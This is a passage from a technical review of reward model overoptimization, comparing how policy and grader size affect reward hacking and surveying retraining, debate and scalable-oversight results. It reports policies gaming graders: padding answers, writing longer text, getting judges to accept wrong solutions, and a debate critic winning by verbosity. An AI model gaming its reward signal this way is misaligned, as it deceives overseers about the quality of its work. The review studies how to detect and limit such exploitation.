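Accuracy falls while the grader's reward rises if p is increasing and the second term is larger than the first. For example, if p rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and q from 0.20 to 0.40, accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.36. The grader hasn't changed, but the policy has moved towards wrong answers that the grader accepts. Moya and colleagues also prove that no analysis of the grader's verdicts alone can detect this, because the verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were right. Detecting it requires independent checks on some of the accepted answers.

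### Whether these results bear on size

This evidence can be read as supporting both size claims. A better grader helped a fixed policy, and if larger graders are usually more accurate, then size helps by improving accuracy. This would fit the hypothesis that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust. The rubric study also suggests that a strong enough grader can stop exploitation from growing during training, at least for a 7B policy over a few hundred steps.

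The other reading is that systematic errors the policy can find matter more than either model's size. The grader that ignored extra features has no size to increase, like the hand-written rewards in the simulations. A 4B policy began padding within about 50 steps, and a larger policy would have little more to discover. A grader's accuracy also doesn't fully predict how well it trains a policy, since reasoning judges that agreed more often with the gold model trained worse story-writing policies.

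Some grader errors may be exploitable only by more capable policies, in which case policy size could matter again. Arunkumar and colleagues found a hint of this with Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model close in size to their main policy. After the usual imitation training, optimizing against the padding-prone grader lowered its true reward by 0.017, which is indistinguishable from zero. After longer imitation training, which made the same-sized model better at the task, the drop was 0.087. But the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, and longer imitation training had no such effect on the Qwen policy. They also planned to test an 8B policy, but it didn't fit in their hardware's memory.

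## What each claim predicts as policies outgrow their graders

Suppose a developer has trained a 1B policy against a 10B reward model and now wants to train a 100B policy against the same reward model. The size ratio rises from 0.1 to 10. Among experiments that located a peak under a learned grader, the widest range of policy sizes was about thirteenfold, so any prediction for a hundredfold increase is an extrapolation. There are four to consider:

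- If the absolute-size claim is right, the 100B policy's gold score peaks at the same KL distance as the 1B policy's.
- If the size-ratio claim is right, the peak comes earlier and lower, as if the reward model had shrunk to 100M parameters.
- If only accuracy matters, the result depends on how often and how badly the reward model misjudges the 100B policy's answers.
- If manipulation matters most, little changes until the policy can find and target the grader's weaknesses, and then exploitation jumps.

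### The two size claims in numbers

The best-of-n formula, R = d(α − βd), can be used to calculate examples of the first two predictions. The examples use invented coefficients: α is 1 throughout, β is 0.5 for the 1B policy, and each tenfold increase in the reward model's size lowers β by 0.1. Under the size-ratio claim, a policy 100 times larger then raises β to 0.7. The middle column covers the case where policy size has half the effect of reward model size.

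| | No effect (absolute-size claim) | Half effect | Full effect (size-ratio claim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β for the 100B policy | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Peak distance, d | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Peak in KL distance | 1.00 nat | 0.69 nats | 0.51 nats |
| Peak in samples, n | about 6 | about 4 | about 3 |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Gold score at best-of-64 | 0.19 | −0.12 | −0.44 |
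| Reward model growth that restores β = 0.5 | none | tenfold | hundredfold |

The peaks differ modestly, but a developer loses more by keeping the old settings. Best-of-64 is already well past the peak for the 1B policy but still beats a single sample. Under the size-ratio claim, the 100B policy does worse with best-of-64 than with a single sample.

The same coefficients have a larger effect in the reinforcement learning formula, where the peak moves from 7.4 to 2.4 nats and its height falls from 1.36 to 1.07.

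All these scores measure each policy's gain over its own starting point, and a 100B policy starts much higher. The developer would probably see a better model and might not notice that it had stopped improving sooner.

### Accuracy on the new policy's answers

The accuracy view gives a number only once the reward model's error on a 100B policy's answers has been measured, because that error also depends on the policy. Wang measured the error of four judges, each grading the initial answers of a 0.5B and a 1.5B policy. The first two data columns show the judge's AUC, and the last two show the share of wrong solutions it accepted late in training.

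| Judge | AUC, 0.5B policy | AUC, 1.5B policy | Wrong solutions accepted, 0.5B policy | Wrong solutions accepted, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.677 | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.697 | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.808 | 86% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.873 | 47% | 54% |

Every judge was less accurate on the larger policy's answers, and the most accurate judge lost the least accuracy. Policy size could therefore matter under the accuracy view, because a fixed grader becomes less accurate as the policy improves. But lower accuracy didn't consistently lead to more exploitation. Only the 7B judge ended up accepting more of the larger policy's wrong solutions, and mistakes in the marking program account for at least part of that difference.

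Wang also tested whether a grader's initial accuracy predicts how badly a policy will exploit it, using three graders that were not part of the earlier analysis and a method fixed before training against them. Ranking the graders by initial AUC gave the right order. A more elaborate predictor, which had fitted the earlier results better, got one of the three pairs wrong. Three graders are too few to settle the question, because a random ranking would be right one time in six. Still, a developer about to reuse an old reward model can measure its accuracy on the new policy's answers with little effort before any training.

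### A policy more capable than its grader

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state the fourth prediction most directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that exploitation of the judge "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model supplies the reward. At Google DeepMind, they trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style maths problems against a smaller, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

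The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at about 73%, then fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts increasingly disagreed with the correct answers. Neither model's parameter count changed during the run, so a policy can outgrow its grader in ability while the size ratio stays fixed.

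When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the policy exploited it sooner. Both size claims predict this, and all the runs started from the same policy, so the experiment doesn't show that the policy overtaking the judge caused the decline.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) formally models oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, in which the gap in their abilities matters. Each player's Elo score for the particular game rises linearly with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, the player is too weak to play the game at all, and on the upper one, extra ability no longer helps.

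A hundredfold larger policy could therefore gain a large advantage over its overseer or none, depending on where it sits between the plateaus. The model also covers chains of oversight, in which each trusted AI checks a stronger one that then becomes the next overseer. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, equivalent to ten-to-one odds in chess, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in a debate game and 9.4% in a war game. In these games the policy is trying to defeat its overseer, whereas the policies in overoptimization experiments so far have mostly just drifted towards answers that the grader overrates.

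### What to spend on

If the absolute-size claim is right, a developer can train one large, accurate reward model and reuse it for every later policy, but if the size-ratio claim is right, the reward model must grow by the same factor as the policy. In general, a policy that is g times larger needs a reward model that is g^(−b/a) times larger.

Making the reward model as large as the policy may add less computation than expected. A network uses roughly as much computation to score an answer as to write it, and roughly three times as much to learn from it. If the policy learns from each answer once, a reward model of the same size adds about 25% to the computation of policy training, and one a hundredth of the size adds about 0.25%. Judges that write out their reasoning use more, as does judging each answer several times. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts for every answer.

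A reward model larger than the policy is harder to obtain than one the same size. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* points out that scaling up reward models isn't always feasible because developers usually build them from extensively pretrained language models. A developer can turn a copy of a 100B policy into a 100B reward model, but a 1,000B reward model needs a 1,000B language model to start from.

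Few researchers have turned their findings into advice about compute budgets. Gao and colleagues conclude that larger policies don't seem to apply more optimization to the reward model. That finding would justify reusing a reward model with a larger policy, but they don't recommend doing so. Raychev and colleagues call reward model scale a major driver of policy quality and report gains from judges larger than the policy. They warn that their fitted slopes are not a rule for dividing computation, and argue that developers should consider the sizes of both models together with the length of training.

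*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training a family of reasoning models, favours a large reward model after comparing sizes from 7B to 72B on the same 7B policy. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its score by writing longer answers, and its results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, depended heavily on whether the scoring corrected for style. With the 72B reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and the style-corrected ArenaHard score was the highest. Accuracy on a 2025 maths contest was also about 3% higher than with the 7B reward model, while coding results differed by less than 1%.

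*Does RLHF Scale?* found a less consistent benefit from a larger reward model when it compared 9B and 32B reward models trained on the same data. The 32B model led to better results on maths, science and coding. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it helped at first but lost ground as the number of sampled answers grew. On AlignBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions and serves users in Chinese, the 9B model was clearly better. The paper suggests that the 32B model may have fitted noise in the preference data.

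These comparisons all hold the policy fixed, so they support using a larger reward model with the current policy but don't show whether the next policy will need an even larger one.

Aouad and colleagues recommend growing the KL budget in step with the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Slower growth misses possible gains, and faster growth risks overoptimization. The rule doesn't depend on the size of the policy or the reward model, so a developer moving to a 100B policy with the same comparisons would keep the same budget. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with actual policy training to future work.

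Kenton and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which each generation of model judges the next, as a natural way for development to proceed. If every generation is ten times larger than the last, the ratio stays at 10 while the judge keeps growing. The size-ratio claim then predicts the same amount of overoptimization in every generation, while the absolute-size claim predicts less each time. A laboratory that trained this way and measured the peak against a fixed standard would learn which claim was closer to the truth.

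### Retraining the reward model

A developer can also keep the reward model's size fixed and update its data by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers, training a new reward model on them, and then continuing to train the policy. This brings the current policy's answers back into the reward model's training distribution, but it doesn't increase the reward model's capacity.

When a developer splits a distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the reinforcement learning formula gives each round a gold gain of

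R(d/k) = (d/k)(α − β·log(d/k)) = (d/k)(α − β·log d + β·log k)

The k rounds together therefore gain βd·log k more than one round over the same distance. This extra gain comes entirely from the β term, so retraining does not reduce the losses that α captures, such as selection on noise.

If the developer instead runs every round to its peak, k rounds give k times the distance and gold gain of one round. With α = 1, two rounds at β = 0.7 would yield a gold gain of 2.15, compared with 1.36 for one round at β = 0.5. The formula therefore implies that a single retraining would more than offset a hundredfold increase in policy size, even if the size-ratio claim is right.

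That result is too good to take literally, because log k grows without limit and the formula therefore implies unlimited gains from ever more frequent retraining. Gao and colleagues' assumption of constant coefficients is doubtful, because each new reward model learns from a different policy's answers. They also assume that the distances add up, on the grounds that d grew steadily during training. But distances add up in full only if the policy keeps moving in the same direction, and a new reward model that corrects an old error may send it partly back.

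### The 2025 test of repeated retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested repeated retraining with a 410M policy, about 6 times the size of the smaller reward model and 2.6 times the size of the larger one. In each of four rounds, the policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model trained on the results. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps.

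The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed each round, but for most methods the improvement levelled off after about three rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth round with every method. In the first round, the policy's gold score fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. When the policy restarted from its original state each round, the fourth round's gold score stayed positive at those distances.

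In the experiment, training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, but using only the latest 1,000, or a mixed sample of the same size, also improved greatly on a single round. Fresh answers therefore help even when the amount of data stays the same, and more data helps further. Part of the early improvement may be specific to this setup, because 1,000 comparisons is below the threshold of about 2,000 in the 2022 experiment.

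The formula's derivation assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped, but policies trained this way performed worst in the experiment. Once one of them had overoptimized in an early round, it rarely recovered, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between where the last one began and where it stopped gave steady improvement. The most reliable method was to train the original policy against the newest reward model each round.

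With a full restart, distances don't accumulate, because the final policy has moved along a single curve. It does better because the reward model has improved, which contradicts the assumption of constant coefficients. The test therefore supports retraining but not the predicted gain of βd·log k.

The 160M reward models also outperformed the 70M ones throughout, so retraining didn't remove the advantage of size.

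Kenton and colleagues doubt that updating the reward model will keep working as policies grow more capable. They prefer debate, in which a second copy of the policy criticizes each answer before the judge decides, so the judge gets better help as the policy improves. In their experiment, debate raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The policy largely kept its gains as training continued, and an extra round of debate made up for a weaker judge.

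The critic also needed a length limit. Without one, it learned to win almost every debate by writing more, so they capped its criticism at 150 words. They compared debate to a frozen judge working alone, not to a judge retrained on fresh answers.
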